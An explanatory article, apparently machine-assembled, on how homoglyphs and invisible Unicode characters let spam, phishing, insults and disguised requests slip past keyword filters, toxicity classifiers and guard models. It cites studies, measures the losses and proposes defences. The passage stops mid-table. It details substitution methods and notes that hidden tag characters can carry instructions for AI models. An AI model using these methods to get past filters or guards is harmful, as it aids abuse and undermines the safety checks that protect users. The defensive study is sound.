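# Look-alike and invisible Unicode characters against safety filters

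## How a word can look the same to a reader and different to a filter

Online services use text filters to find spam, abuse and dangerous requests in the messages people send. A filter processes the numbers a computer stores for each character, while a reader sees the shapes on the screen, and different numbers can produce shapes that look the same. Someone can try to get a word past a filter by replacing one of its letters with a look-alike from another alphabet, or by inserting an invisible character. The filter then receives a different string, though the reader notices little or no change.

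### Characters, code points and glyphs

Nearly all modern text uses Unicode, a standard that assigns every character a number called a code point. Code points run from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal (base 16), which allows 1,114,112 of them. The prefix U+ marks a code point, as in U+0061 for the Latin letter a. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of characters then in the standard at 143,859.

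The shape a reader sees on the screen, called a glyph, comes from the font rather than the code point. The Unicode Standard's *General Structure* chapter gives the example of the Cyrillic letter п, which is U+043F in both Russia and Serbia even though its customary italic shape differs between them. Different code points can also share a shape. The Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets each have a letter o, and most fonts draw all three alike, but Unicode gives each its own number. The same is true of Latin a (U+0061) and Cyrillic а (U+0430).

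Look-alike letters have separate codes because Unicode merges duplicates within a script (a writing system such as Latin or Cyrillic) but keeps scripts apart. English, French and German therefore share one letter y, while Russian has its own а. Whistler (2023) gives several reasons for keeping the European alphabets separate, and two seem most important. First, older character sets already distinguished them, so merging them in a universal standard would have garbled existing data. Second, merging would have broken the conversion between capital and small letters. The capital shape H becomes h in Latin, н in Cyrillic and η in Greek, so a program would have to guess the language before converting a merged H to lowercase. One character set for mobile phones, GSM 03.38, did merge the Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes, but it had to leave out small Greek letters, and merging never spread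 beyond such special uses.

Nor can anyone tidy the twins away now. The Consortium guarantees that it will never remove a character or move it to another number.

To store or send a code point, software turns it into bytes, usually by the UTF-8 scheme, which Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, reports for 98.3% of websites. UTF-8 spends one byte on a plain Latin letter and up to four on other characters. Latin a is the single byte 61 and Cyrillic а is the pair D0 B0. The word "account" thus has several possible encodings that a reader would take for the same word:

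| What the reader sees | What the sender changed | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| account | nothing | 7 | 61 63 63 6F 75 6E 74 |
| аccount | Cyrillic а in first place | 7 | D0 B0 63 63 6F 75 6E 74 |
| ａccount | full-width a in first place | 7 | EF BD 81 63 63 6F 75 6E 74 |
| account | a zero-width space after "ac" | 8 | 61 63 E2 80 8B 63 6F 75 6E 74 |

### The kinds of disguise

The Cyrillic а is a homoglyph, a character that looks the same or nearly the same as another with a different code point. Homoglyphs can also occur within a single script. A capital I and a small l are hard to tell apart in many fonts, and the pair "rn" can pass for "m". Resemblance depends on the font, so a swap that nobody would notice on one device may stand out on another.

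Full-width letters belong to a different group, the styled variants, which also includes superscript letters and mathematical alphabets in bold, script and double-struck forms. Unicode took full-width letters from East Asian character sets, where a Latin letter sometimes had to fill the same square as a Chinese character. Text in these styles looks odd, but people can still read it. Styled variants are easier for defenders to handle because Unicode's own data map most of them to the ordinary letter. The normalization form NFKC relies on these mappings, and Unicode has no such mapping between Cyrillic а and Latin a.

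Some Unicode characters display nothing. The best known is the zero-width space, U+200B, and *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) lists 24 that could be used in an attack. Pajola and Conti entered "I wanna kill you", which has 16 visible characters, into Google Translate with 15 invisible ones added, and the service returned the Italian for "I love you". Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. The zero-width joiner combines separate emoji into one picture. The emoji of a woman juggling, for example, can be made of a juggler, a skin tone, a joiner, a female sign and another invisible character that selects the colour version. When a font simply lacks a glyph for a character, most software draws a box or a question mark, which a reader can see.

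Control characters can also make text appear in a different order from the one in which it is stored. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode has controls that override text direction where scripts mix. Boucher and colleagues stored an account number as 4321 and wrapped it in these controls, so the screen showed "Send money to account 1234". A translation system used the stored order and produced a French sentence with 4321 in it. Other controls, such as the backspace, can hide text that is still in the string. These are harder to use because display programs differ in how they handle them and most systems do not copy the deleted text to the clipboard.

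*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested whether examples of look-alike and invisible characters survive being sent over SMS and its successor, RCS. The examples arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. The study covered only these two kinds of unnoticeable disguise.

### From web addresses to text classifiers

Swindlers first used look-alike characters to fool people rather than filters. The earliest case Boucher and colleagues found dates from July 2000, when someone collected PayPal passwords using the address paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final lowercase l. The trick needed only the basic English character set, as the Unicode Consortium noted in *Unicode Security Considerations* (2010).

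International domain names greatly widened the choice of look-alike characters. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher described the danger in February 2002 in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. They started from an earlier hoax, in which a counterfeit Bloomberg page announced a takeover of PairGain and sent PairGain's shares up 31% before they collapsed. The page had a numerical address, which a careful investor could have spotted. An address spelled bloomberg.com with a Russian о and е would have looked genuine. To show that the method was feasible, the two registered microsoft.com with a Russian с and о.

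By 2005, homograph attacks worked in most browsers. Full Disclosure's *state of homograph attacks* (2005), an advisory that Eric Johanson posted to a security mailing list, named Firefox, Safari and Opera among the browsers that would open a false paypal.com spelled with one Cyrillic а. Internet Explorer was unaffected only because it did not yet support international domain names. The domain-name standard had suggested a visible warning when a name mixed scripts, but many implementations gave none, as CircleID complained. Most browsers now show a suspicious name in its encoded form, here xn--pypal-4ve.com, which does not look like paypal.com. Ordinary prose has no such encoded form, and no registry that could refuse a look-alike word.

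Spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) gives examples such as "v1@gra" and "mort gage", which people can read easily. According to *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam* (2007), spammers first turned to pictures of text, and when filters began to flag those, randomly swapping in look-alike Unicode characters became an attractive way to hide blacklisted words. By 2018, the developers of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, were discussing zero-width characters found in sextortion emails, in which blackmailers threaten to expose someone's sexual activity.

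Researchers studied machine-learned text classifiers last. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) showed that replacing characters with visually similar ones sharply reduced the performance of several language systems but affected human readers only mildly or not at all. In 2021 Boucher and colleagues extended the tests to invisible characters and characters that reorder or delete text.

### One word through four filters

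Suppose a service wants to catch messages that ask people for their account details, and a sender writes "account" with a Cyrillic а. Whether the service catches the message depends on the kind of filter it uses.

A keyword list looks for exact strings. If it is searching for "account" (61 63 63 6F 75 6E 74) and finds D0 where it needs 61, it reports no match, even though the other six letters are the same. Operators can write looser patterns, but these have a poor record. Lee and Ng tried a tool that generated such patterns for SpamAssassin, and it missed 6 of their 12 example disguises. The number of possible spellings also grows far faster than anyone can add rules.

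A toxicity classifier, such as Google's well-known Perspective, is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, often from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold and acts on any text that scores above it. Before the model can score a text, a tokenizer has to cut it into units and look each one up in a vocabulary. Look-alike and invisible characters disrupt this step.

Older classifiers often used a vocabulary of whole words. That vocabulary includes "account" but almost certainly not "аccount" with a Cyrillic "а", so the tokenizer either drops the look-alike word or replaces it with a catch-all token, usually written UNK for "unknown". "Send me your аccount details" then becomes "send me your UNK details". Every unfamiliar word gets the same token, so in Pajola and Conti's example, a small vocabulary turns "Liam meets Noel" into "UNK meets UNK". The model can't recover a word once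 the tokenizer has dropped or replaced it.

Pajola and Conti also measured how much the choice of unit matters. They trained classifiers to separate positive from negative tweets, took about 75,000 negative tweets with at least one recognizably negative word, and hid invisible characters inside those words. The figures for their recurrent networks, an older type of neural model, give the percentage of negative tweets that the model wrongly called positive:

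| Unit | Unknown units | No disguise | One invisible character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | dropped | 6.9 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| Word | replaced by UNK | 6.3 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Character | replaced by UNK | 7.6 | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| Character | dropped | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

For the word-based models, one invisible character does as much damage as a dozen, because the model loses the word either way. The character-based model that drops unknown characters is immune, because dropping the invisible ones restores the original word. Its error rate even fell slightly, which is odd because it should have received the same letters in both cases. It would not be immune to look-alikes, since dropping an unknown Cyrillic а from "аccount" leaves "ccount". The test also covered sentiment rather than abuse, so the percentages are better evidence about tokenizers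 than about any moderation service.

Most later classifiers use sub-words. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of training text. Frequent words end up as one token and rare ones as several fragments. An altered word tends to break up. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, says such a word becomes either UNK or the wrong sub-words. The study also found that an automatic search for the most damaging changes often selected names and main verbs. A sender therefore needs to disguise only the few words that determine the classifier's decision.

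Many current language models build their vocabulary from bytes and include all 256 byte values, so they can represent any string. Plain "account" is common enough to be a single token. The version disguised with a Cyrillic а might become a token for the bytes D0 B0, which are frequent in Russian text, followed by "cc" and "ount", though the exact split varies between tokenizers. The original string can be rebuilt from these pieces. But the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the embeddings of the fragments have no built-in connection to the embedding of "account". Embeddings usually start out random, and the model has to learn any link between Cyrillic а and Latin a from its training text.

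A guard model is a classifier that checks what goes into a language model or what comes out of it. Many guard models are smaller language models with this kind of modern tokenizer, so they receive the word in odd but readable pieces. The surrounding words also help, since few words ending in "ount" fit after "send me your bank". Whether the guard classifies the text correctly depends on its size and training data. Checking the output is easier in one respect, because the language model will usually reply in ordinary spelling even when the request was disguised.

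The last line of defence is the language model's own training to refuse harmful requests. A model has to decipher a disguised request before it can refuse it or carry it out, so if it cannot read the disguised word, the sender gets no useful answer. Problems arise when a guard fails on a string that the larger model behind it reads easily. The model may also understand the request while its refusal training, which probably relied mostly on normal spelling, fails to take effect. For a chatbot, the guard's absolute ability to read disguised text therefore matters less than whether it reads such text at least as well as the model it protects.

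### Recall, precision and F1

Three figures turn up in almost every test of a filter. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. F1 combines them into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

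Take 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags 90 of them, 80 rightly and 10 wrongly. Now let the senders disguise their harmful messages, and suppose that the filter catches only half as many as before:

| | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Ordinary, flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spelling | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Disguised | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

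Recall halves while precision hardly changes, so an operator who reviews only flagged messages would notice little wrong. Blocking every message that contains a Cyrillic letter restores recall, but precision collapses as soon as Russian speakers start sending messages.

F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are. If the first filter receives 9,000 ordinary messages instead of 900, it will flag 100 of them at the same false-alarm rate. Its recall is still 0.80, but its precision drops to 0.44 and its F1 to 0.57. Test sets often contain a much higher share of harmful text than live traffic does, and an F1 score from such a set will overstate how well the filter will perform on live traffic.

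## What disguised words look like in real traffic

A test set can also contain the wrong disguises, because Unicode has so many characters that replacements picked at random mostly produce text nobody sends. Someone who runs a filter should first find out which characters people really use, since those are most worth handling. A few collections give an idea of this for tweets and email, though each leaves something out.

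### Offensive tweets with Cyrillic letters

In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco searched Twitter (now X) for disguised insults. They started with 41 words that American college students had ranked as the most offensive in English. A script then replaced one letter at a time with its Cyrillic look-alike from the Unicode Consortium's list of confusables, characters that people easily mistake for one another. "Loser", one of the 41 words, gives four such spellings, with a Cyrillic letter for the o, s, e or r. The l is unchanged because the team had no Cyrillic look-alike for it.

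The 41 words produced 247 spellings, and the team searched for all of them in December 2022. Of these, 156 turned up at least one tweet. After removing duplicates the team had 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts, the oldest from February 2009. They then counted every character they classed as non-Latin, leaving out emoji:

| Characters | Distinct characters | Occurrences | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
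| Cyrillic look-alikes of Latin letters | 27 | 1,264,406 | 83% |
| Other Cyrillic characters | 72 | 125,973 | 8% |
| All others | 1,182 | 136,346 | 9% |
| Total | 1,281 | 1,526,725 | 100% |

The Cyrillic vowels е (295,039 occurrences), о (238,643) and а (225,668) make up half of the total. Cooper and colleagues suggest that users may prefer look-alikes for vowels. The counts may also just reflect that e, a and o are among the most common letters in English and that their Cyrillic counterparts look identical to them in most fonts.

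Outside Cyrillic, the most frequent characters were í, σ and α, which again stand for vowels. These three make up more than half of the occurrences in their group, and the other 1,179 characters share about 62,000, or some 50 each. A short replacement table would undo most of the disguise in these tweets, but a complete one would be very long. It would also go out of date, because *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) found new look-alikes in the tweets of every year from 2009 to 2022.

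The average tweet contained almost 17 of the counted characters, far more than it takes to hide one word. Many writers probably altered the whole message, perhaps with a conversion tool.

The dominance of Cyrillic is largely a product of the search. Every query contained a Cyrillic letter, so every tweet it found had at least one. The team chose Cyrillic partly because Twitter's normalization of search terms left Cyrillic letters unchanged. The search could not find tweets disguised only with Greek letters, accents or invisible characters. It also missed tweets that replaced two different letters in the same insult, unless another word in the tweet matched. The dataset also doesn't show how common disguise is, because the team did not count the same insults in plain spelling, and the search could only return tweets that were still online.

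The variety is more trustworthy than the proportions, because the 1,182 characters in the third row appeared even though the search did not target any of them.

Twitter's own software also mislabelled the language of most of these tweets. It labelled 62% as Czech, which does not use Cyrillic, and only 24% as English. Most of the rest were labelled Russian, Vietnamese or undetermined. In a random sample of 700, human annotators classed 92% as English, while Twitter had classed only 21% as English. If a service picks a classifier by language, a wrong label can send an English insult to a Czech model or to no model at all.

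### Seven classifiers on 700 of the tweets

The two annotators judged 98% of the 700 tweets offensive but only 40% hate speech, which they defined as derogatory or hateful language about people's gender, race, religion or another protected characteristic. Of the hate speech, 88% was misogynistic.

Cooper and colleagues then ran seven publicly available hate-speech classifiers on the sample. All were versions of BERT or RoBERTa, two widely used language models from 2018 and 2019. Each classifier received the tweets as posted, then with the Cyrillic look-alikes turned back into Latin letters, and then with all look-alikes turned back. A script handled the Cyrillic, but people had to do the rest by hand, because none of the five software libraries the team examined could do the whole job. One of them, Unidecode, converts letters by sound, so it turns Cyrillic п into p where the writer meant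 n.

In a final test, the team trained the classifiers on the disguised tweets. They split the sample into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

| Classifier | F1 as posted | F1, Cyrillic restored | F1, all restored | F1 after training on disguised tweets | Recall as posted | Recall, all restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
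| 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The disguise mainly lowered the classifiers' recall. Averaged over the seven classifiers, recall was 0.32 on the tweets as posted, 0.69 with the Cyrillic restored and 0.74 with everything restored, while average precision rose only from 0.56 to 0.62. Restoring a couple of dozen Cyrillic letters achieved nearly nine-tenths of the recall gain from full restoration. That share would be smaller for tweets collected with a search that relied less on Cyrillic.

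The classifiers scored poorly even on restored tweets. A filter that flagged all 700 tweets would have a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. Every classifier had a lower F1 than that on the original tweets, and the best reached only 0.71 on fully restored ones. Classifier 4, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.46, came close to flagging everything. Almost every tweet in the sample is offensive, so the classifiers had to distinguish hatred from mere swearing, which is hard even when the words are spelled normally.

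After training, five classifiers scored above 0.85 on disguised text, well above any of their scores on clean text without training, so learning to read look-alikes can't explain the whole gain. They must also have learned how these two annotators labelled tweets from one narrow search, and an operator should not expect 0.88 elsewhere. Classifier 2 stayed at 0.41, possibly because its original training data covered only hatred over nationality and LGBTQ+ identity, which was rare in the sample.

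### Blackmail emails

The most useful public dataset of phishing text is probably the one in *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It was built from 262,258 emails that members of the public reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022, and the examples are mostly sextortion. Language labels were a problem here too, because existing detectors struggled with disguised English. The team had to train their own model to pick out the English emails.

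The final dataset had 325,580 sentences, and 26,591 of them (about one in twelve) contained disguised words. Recipients chose what to report, so this rate doesn't apply to email in general.

The senders disguised more than the words a filter might look for. They altered 58% of the words and 26% of the characters in the disguised sentences, using 317 different replacement characters. They altered the word "you" most often. Lee and colleagues counted 369 disguised spellings of "your" and 293 of "email". The letter i had the most replacements, 34, followed by a with 28 and o with 27.

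The sentences also fell into groups by how much of the text the sender had changed. In one group, senders had replaced 7 to 9% of the characters, often with accented vowels. In another, they had replaced 32 to 34% and used Greek letters. In a third, they had replaced 66 to 68%, using letters from several scripts, including an Armenian letter for h. These separate groups would make sense if many senders shared a few templates or conversion tools. If so, working out one tool's substitutions would cover a good share of the messages.

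Lee and colleagues made artificial test data by replacing each character in the 298,989 undisguised sentences with a probability of 20%. The result had a single peak, instead of the three in the real data, and used 525 replacement characters. All five methods the team tried for restoring the original words did better on the real sentences than on the artificial ones. A lookup table of look-alikes, for example, got 55% of words right in real sentences and 34% in artificial ones. Randomly altered text can therefore make a defence look worse than it would be in use.

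The dataset is no help with invisible characters. The team deleted zero-width characters and soft hyphens while cleaning the text.

### Invisible characters in phishing email

A soft hyphen (U+00AD) marks a place where a word may break at the end of a line, and most email programs don't display it otherwise. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, reports that phishing emails were using it by 2010. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) described a steady rise in the use of soft hyphens and word joiners (U+2060), another invisible character. Some campaigns put invisible characters into every word.

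Senders usually put invisible characters in the body of the message, but Kopriva (2025), in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line*, found a message with 14 soft hyphens in its subject, which read "Your Password is About to Expire". The subject was encoded in Base64, a standard way to represent bytes as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, so a program that searched the raw header for soft hyphens would have found none.

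A far larger campaign began in February 2026, and Microsoft (2026) described it that September. The emails offered business loans and credit lines. The senders put an invisible tag space (U+E0020) inside words such as "funding", so that a filter received "fun", a tag character and "ding". Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) are an invisible copy of the basic English character set that Unicode originally provided for labelling the language of a text. Security researchers had made them well known by using them to hide instructions that an AI model would read and a person would not see. Microsoft found the campaign while searching email for such instructions, but the messages it examined had none.

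Microsoft's search matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none on Sundays. By late March the weekday figure had dropped by roughly 80%, and after May 15 few messages remained. The date of the peak is unclear because, as TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes, Microsoft's text gives February 26 but one of its chart captions gives February 11.

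More than 99% of the messages set off parts of Microsoft's filter that did not depend on detecting the tag characters. These included checks on sender and link reputation, authentication, and machine-learned spam classifiers. The filter can also take a picture of a message and read the words in it, where "funding" is intact.

A service with only a keyword list would have had none of these, and it would have missed the split words unless it removed tag characters first. The 99% is a good argument against relying on keywords alone, but it doesn't show that disguise is harmless. This campaign was easy to recognize in other ways. It used about 150 sender domains with names like digitalcapitalboost and advancefundingboost, and about 92% of its mail came from one block of network addresses. A disguised insult in a chat usually has no such identifying details, so the filter has little to go on except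 the text.

The figure also comes from the company that sells the filter and covers only mail that the filter processed. TNW concluded that the evasion failed. Against Microsoft it mostly did, but the remaining 1% could still have been about 20,000 messages on a busy day.

The block of addresses belonged to ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation gives the same result for a message with or without invisible characters. If that was already true in February, its moderation would also have let the messages through without those characters, since millions of them went out through its service.

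The wider campaign began months before the senders used tag characters and continued after they stopped. A rule for one character may therefore work for only a few months.

### Look-alikes in names and subject lines

In July 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three cases from real email. In all three, the sender was impersonating someone else, so the look-alikes had to fool the recipient as well as the filter.

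In one case, attackers shared a Google Drive file from an account that imitated a large American financial company, using look-alike letters in the account name. The file asked the recipient to click a button marked "VERIFY". Built-in filters did not recognize the impersonation. The notification came from Google's own service, so checking the sending server's reputation would have helped little.

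Another email posed as a request to sign a document. The display name included the word "Confidential" spelled with some Cyrillic letters. The subject line had an altered version of the recipient's company name and the word "Statement", with an Armenian letter for the S and Cyrillic letters for the a and both e's. The mail platform classed the message as valid and delivered it to the inbox. The remaining case was a fake payment warning made to look like it came from Spotify, whose name the sender spelled with a mix of Latin, Greek, Armenian and Cyrillic letters.

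Unit 42 chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such emails get through. They do show that a filter that checks only the body of a message can miss the disguised words.

### How to sample one's own traffic

An operator should count look-alike and invisible characters in the text as it arrived, before any cleaning step removes them. Encoded headers and HTML still need decoding first. The sample should include subject lines and display names and, on a social network, usernames and profiles.

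A small random sample is not enough, because disguised words may be rare. If one message in 10,000 contains one, a random sample of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none. Counting characters takes little compute, so a program can scan weeks of traffic and people can read a selection of what it finds.

**Scripts within words.** Unicode's data files assign a script to every letter, which makes it easy to list words that mix Latin with Cyrillic, Greek or Armenian. The count has to be by word, since a message with one English and one Russian sentence contains two scripts and nothing suspicious. Some disguises of "account" escape this count:

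| Change to "account" | Letters by script | Invisible characters | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic а in first place | 6 Latin, 1 Cyrillic | 0 | script count |
| á in first place | 7 Latin | 0 | neither count |
| full-width a in first place | 7 Latin | 0 | neither count |
| tag space after "ac" | 7 Latin | 1 | invisible-character count |

Accented letters are a serious gap. The most frequent non-Cyrillic character in the tweets was í, which Unicode classes as Latin, and accented vowels were typical of one of the three groups of blackmail sentences. A separate count of all letters outside plain a to z in messages that otherwise look English would be useful. Names and borrowed words such as "café" will add to the count, but their number should be fairly constant from week to week.

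A word made up entirely of look-alikes also escapes a check for mixed scripts, because it contains only one script. Cooper and colleagues (2025) listed 2,433 disguised spellings from 1,000 of the tweets, and 172 were of this kind. A single Cyrillic word in an English sentence is therefore worth checking.

Each invisible code point needs its own count, with a note of whether it appears between two letters. Microsoft's first search flagged every tag character, so it kept matching the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them. With those emoji excluded, the remaining matches were few and mostly harmless, so the jump on February 9 was obvious. Soft hyphens have ordinary uses in formatting, so a sudden rise in them is more informative than the total. Counts also need a breakdown by sender, because the finance-themed domains produced about 96% of Microsoft's matches and a plain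 total would have mostly reflected one campaign.

**Wrong language labels.** An operator can run a language detector on both the original message and a copy with known look-alikes replaced and invisible characters removed. Messages whose label changes, for example from Czech to English, belong in the sample. This comparison will miss look-alikes that aren't in the replacement table, but the operator may still notice them when an account that always posts in English suddenly has a run of posts labelled Czech or Vietnamese.

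Reviewers then have to read a sample of the matches, because many will be innocent. Palo Alto Networks' *Usage of homograph characters detected in an email* lists the severity of the company's own alert for look-alike characters as "Informational". A few hundred messages are enough for a rough estimate of how many are harmful. With 700 tweets, Cooper and colleagues could estimate the share of hate speech at 40%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Reviewers should also store the plain spelling of each disguised message beside the untouched original, so that the operator can later run the filter on both and measure the difference.

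## Measuring how much a toxicity classifier loses

An operator who stores disguised messages beside their plain spellings can run a classifier on both and compare the results. In most published tests, researchers instead start with plainly spelled insults, alter them and record how far the scores fall. The best-known tests date from 2017 to 2021 and their classifiers are old, but their designs are still worth knowing, because the difference between a 75% loss in one test and a 30% loss in another may reflect the design more than the classifier.

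### Google's Perspective in 2017

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Perspective on February 24, 2017, soon after its release. They took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's website and altered the offensive words by adding full stops or spaces, or by doubling or swapping letters. The average toxicity score fell from 85% to 14%. The largest fall, from 86% to 2%, was for a sentence that called people stupid.

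None of these changes involved look-alike or invisible Unicode characters, so the test is evidence about unusual spelling in general. It also shows only that such changes can work, not how well they typically work, because the team could try several and keep one that did. When they altered offensive words at random, Perspective performed somewhat better.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested for false alarms by adding "not" to the same phrases, and the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective was evidently reacting to the offensive words themselves, which helps explain why hiding those words worked so well.

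In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) ran a much larger test. They chose 24 comments from the same website, all scoring above 0.6, and used a program to make 1,000 random variants of each at two strengths. The program altered only the offensive words, using keyboard symbols, extra punctuation and repeated letters. The average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter strength and for 22 at the heavier one.

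A second program then searched the variants for disguised forms of listed words and restored the plain spelling. Average scores returned to within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments in the lighter version and 20 in the heavier one. The largest remaining gap was 0.26. Processing time roughly doubled.

An operator will probably do worse, because the second program's list contained the words the team had disguised, and real senders will disguise others. The team also did not disguise any harmless comments, so the test did not measure how often the program would turn an innocent word into an insult.

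Some of the 48,000 variants were hardly disguised. The lighter version often left three-letter words unchanged, and "moron" could change only in capitalization unless the program also added punctuation or repeated a letter. Perspective caught many of these variants, which made it look more robust than it was. A test should therefore count how many items really changed.

Perspective changed during the study. Its scores for the original comments rose between February and September 2017, and Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano reported the later scores. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Google updated the model without version numbers, so nobody can now reproduce the old results.

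Perspective was still in service in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the last day. Jigsaw, the Google group behind Perspective, stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service. An operator who relies on Perspective should compare it with any replacement before the shutdown, and should keep the texts as well as the scores.

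### Random look-alikes and human readers

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* came closer to the Unicode problem. It introduced a program that replaces each character, with a chosen probability, by one of up to 20 similar characters. The paper tested the program on a public set of comments with six labels, such as "threat" and "insult", and on three other language tasks.

Six people tried to write down the original text of altered sentences, to check that it was still readable. Many tests leave out this step. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, they recovered at least 93% of characters on average. They found simple accents much easier than more varied replacements, but the models did about equally badly on both, so how hard a text is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a classifier.

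Toxicity classification was the least affected of the four tasks. Its score dropped by 30% only when the program replaced 90% of the characters. But a 30% drop is large for the measure used, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the score can't fall by much more than half. If a classifier starts at 0.97, a 30% drop takes it to 0.68, well over halfway to the score for guessing.

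AUC also doesn't depend on the filter's threshold. If a disguise lowers the scores of toxic and harmless comments alike, their ranking, and so the AUC, may hardly change. But a filter that acts on scores above 0.8 could still miss most of the toxic comments. An operator needs to measure recall and false alarms at the threshold the filter uses.

Replacing only 10% of characters lowered the overall toxicity level of 24.1% of the toxic comments and raised that of 3.2% of the non-toxic ones. The effect depended heavily on which words changed. In 55% of the cases where the level dropped, the program had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive terms. Changing one such word lowered an abusive comment's score from 3.29 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 6, while adding an accent to the word "he" in another comment made almost no difference.

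### "Bad Characters"

The program in that study picked characters at random. Boucher and colleagues instead looked for the changes that would do the most damage, so their results are closer to a worst case. They tested four kinds of change separately: invisible characters, look-alikes, control characters that reorder text, and control characters that delete it. They made between zero and five changes to each sentence.

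The tests covered eight systems. Three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Perspective. The other five were open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The open models translated text, detected toxic comments, judged whether one sentence contradicts another, found names, or recognized emotions.

Boucher and colleagues found that look-alikes, reordering and deletion reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75% on 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions. This is the only toxicity figure they state in the text, though they also plot curves showing the results for each number of changes. Across all the tasks combined, one change was enough to significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and three were enough to make most of them useless.

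Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier. The team thinks this is most likely because its tokenizer discards them. The models for names and emotions were also unaffected. An average over all four disguises would have hidden this, and an operator whose tokenizer discards invisible characters might have spent time defending against them unnecessarily.

The Perspective test used only 50 sentences, so if a classifier catches half of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The sample is large enough to detect a large drop in detection but too small to compare one disguise with another. Boucher's 2024 thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, reports the same toxicity experiments, so it is not an independent confirmation.

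In the most striking example, the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after five characters were added, each followed by a backspace that hid it on the screen. The altered sentence contained no look-alikes or invisible letters. Backspaces are hard to use outside a test, so this is probably the least practical of the four disguises. The example shows that a classifier can fail completely on text that looks normal, but it is weak evidence about the messages a service will receive.

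Hiding a model's probabilities from attackers may not help much. In the test on contradictory sentences, changes aimed at a particular wrong answer succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when the team could see the probabilities and 79.6% when they could see only the model's answer.

Boucher and colleagues proposed a defense for each disguise and one for all of them:

| Disguise | Proposed defense | Cost or difficulty |
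|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | remove a standard set, or add them to the tokenizer's vocabulary | some applications need these characters |
| Look-alikes | replace rare characters with their common twins | Unicode is so large that a full table is very hard to make |
| Reordering | remove the controls, warn about them, or put the text in its displayed order | some text that mixes writing directions needs the controls |
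| Deletion | carry out the deletions first, or warn about them | small, since few inputs need such characters |
| All four | draw the text as an image and read it back with character recognition | translation quality 6.2% lower, and more computing |

They tested only the last defence, on 500 sentences for the Facebook translation model. It stopped every attack with invisible, reordering or deleting characters and most of those with look-alikes. The 6.2% is the loss on undisguised sentences, where the recognition software sometimes misread a letter. A service that receives few disguised messages would incur that loss on nearly all its traffic. The figure might be quite different for a toxicity classifier, where one misread letter matters only if it is in an important word.

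### How loss grows with the share of letters changed

None of these toxicity tests includes a table of recall against the share of letters replaced. The clearest recent figures come from detectors of AI-written text, which classify a text as written by a person or a language model. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a RoBERTa-based detector on machine-written texts, replacing a growing share of the letters with look-alikes.

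| Letters replaced | Average replacements per text | Texts still detected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
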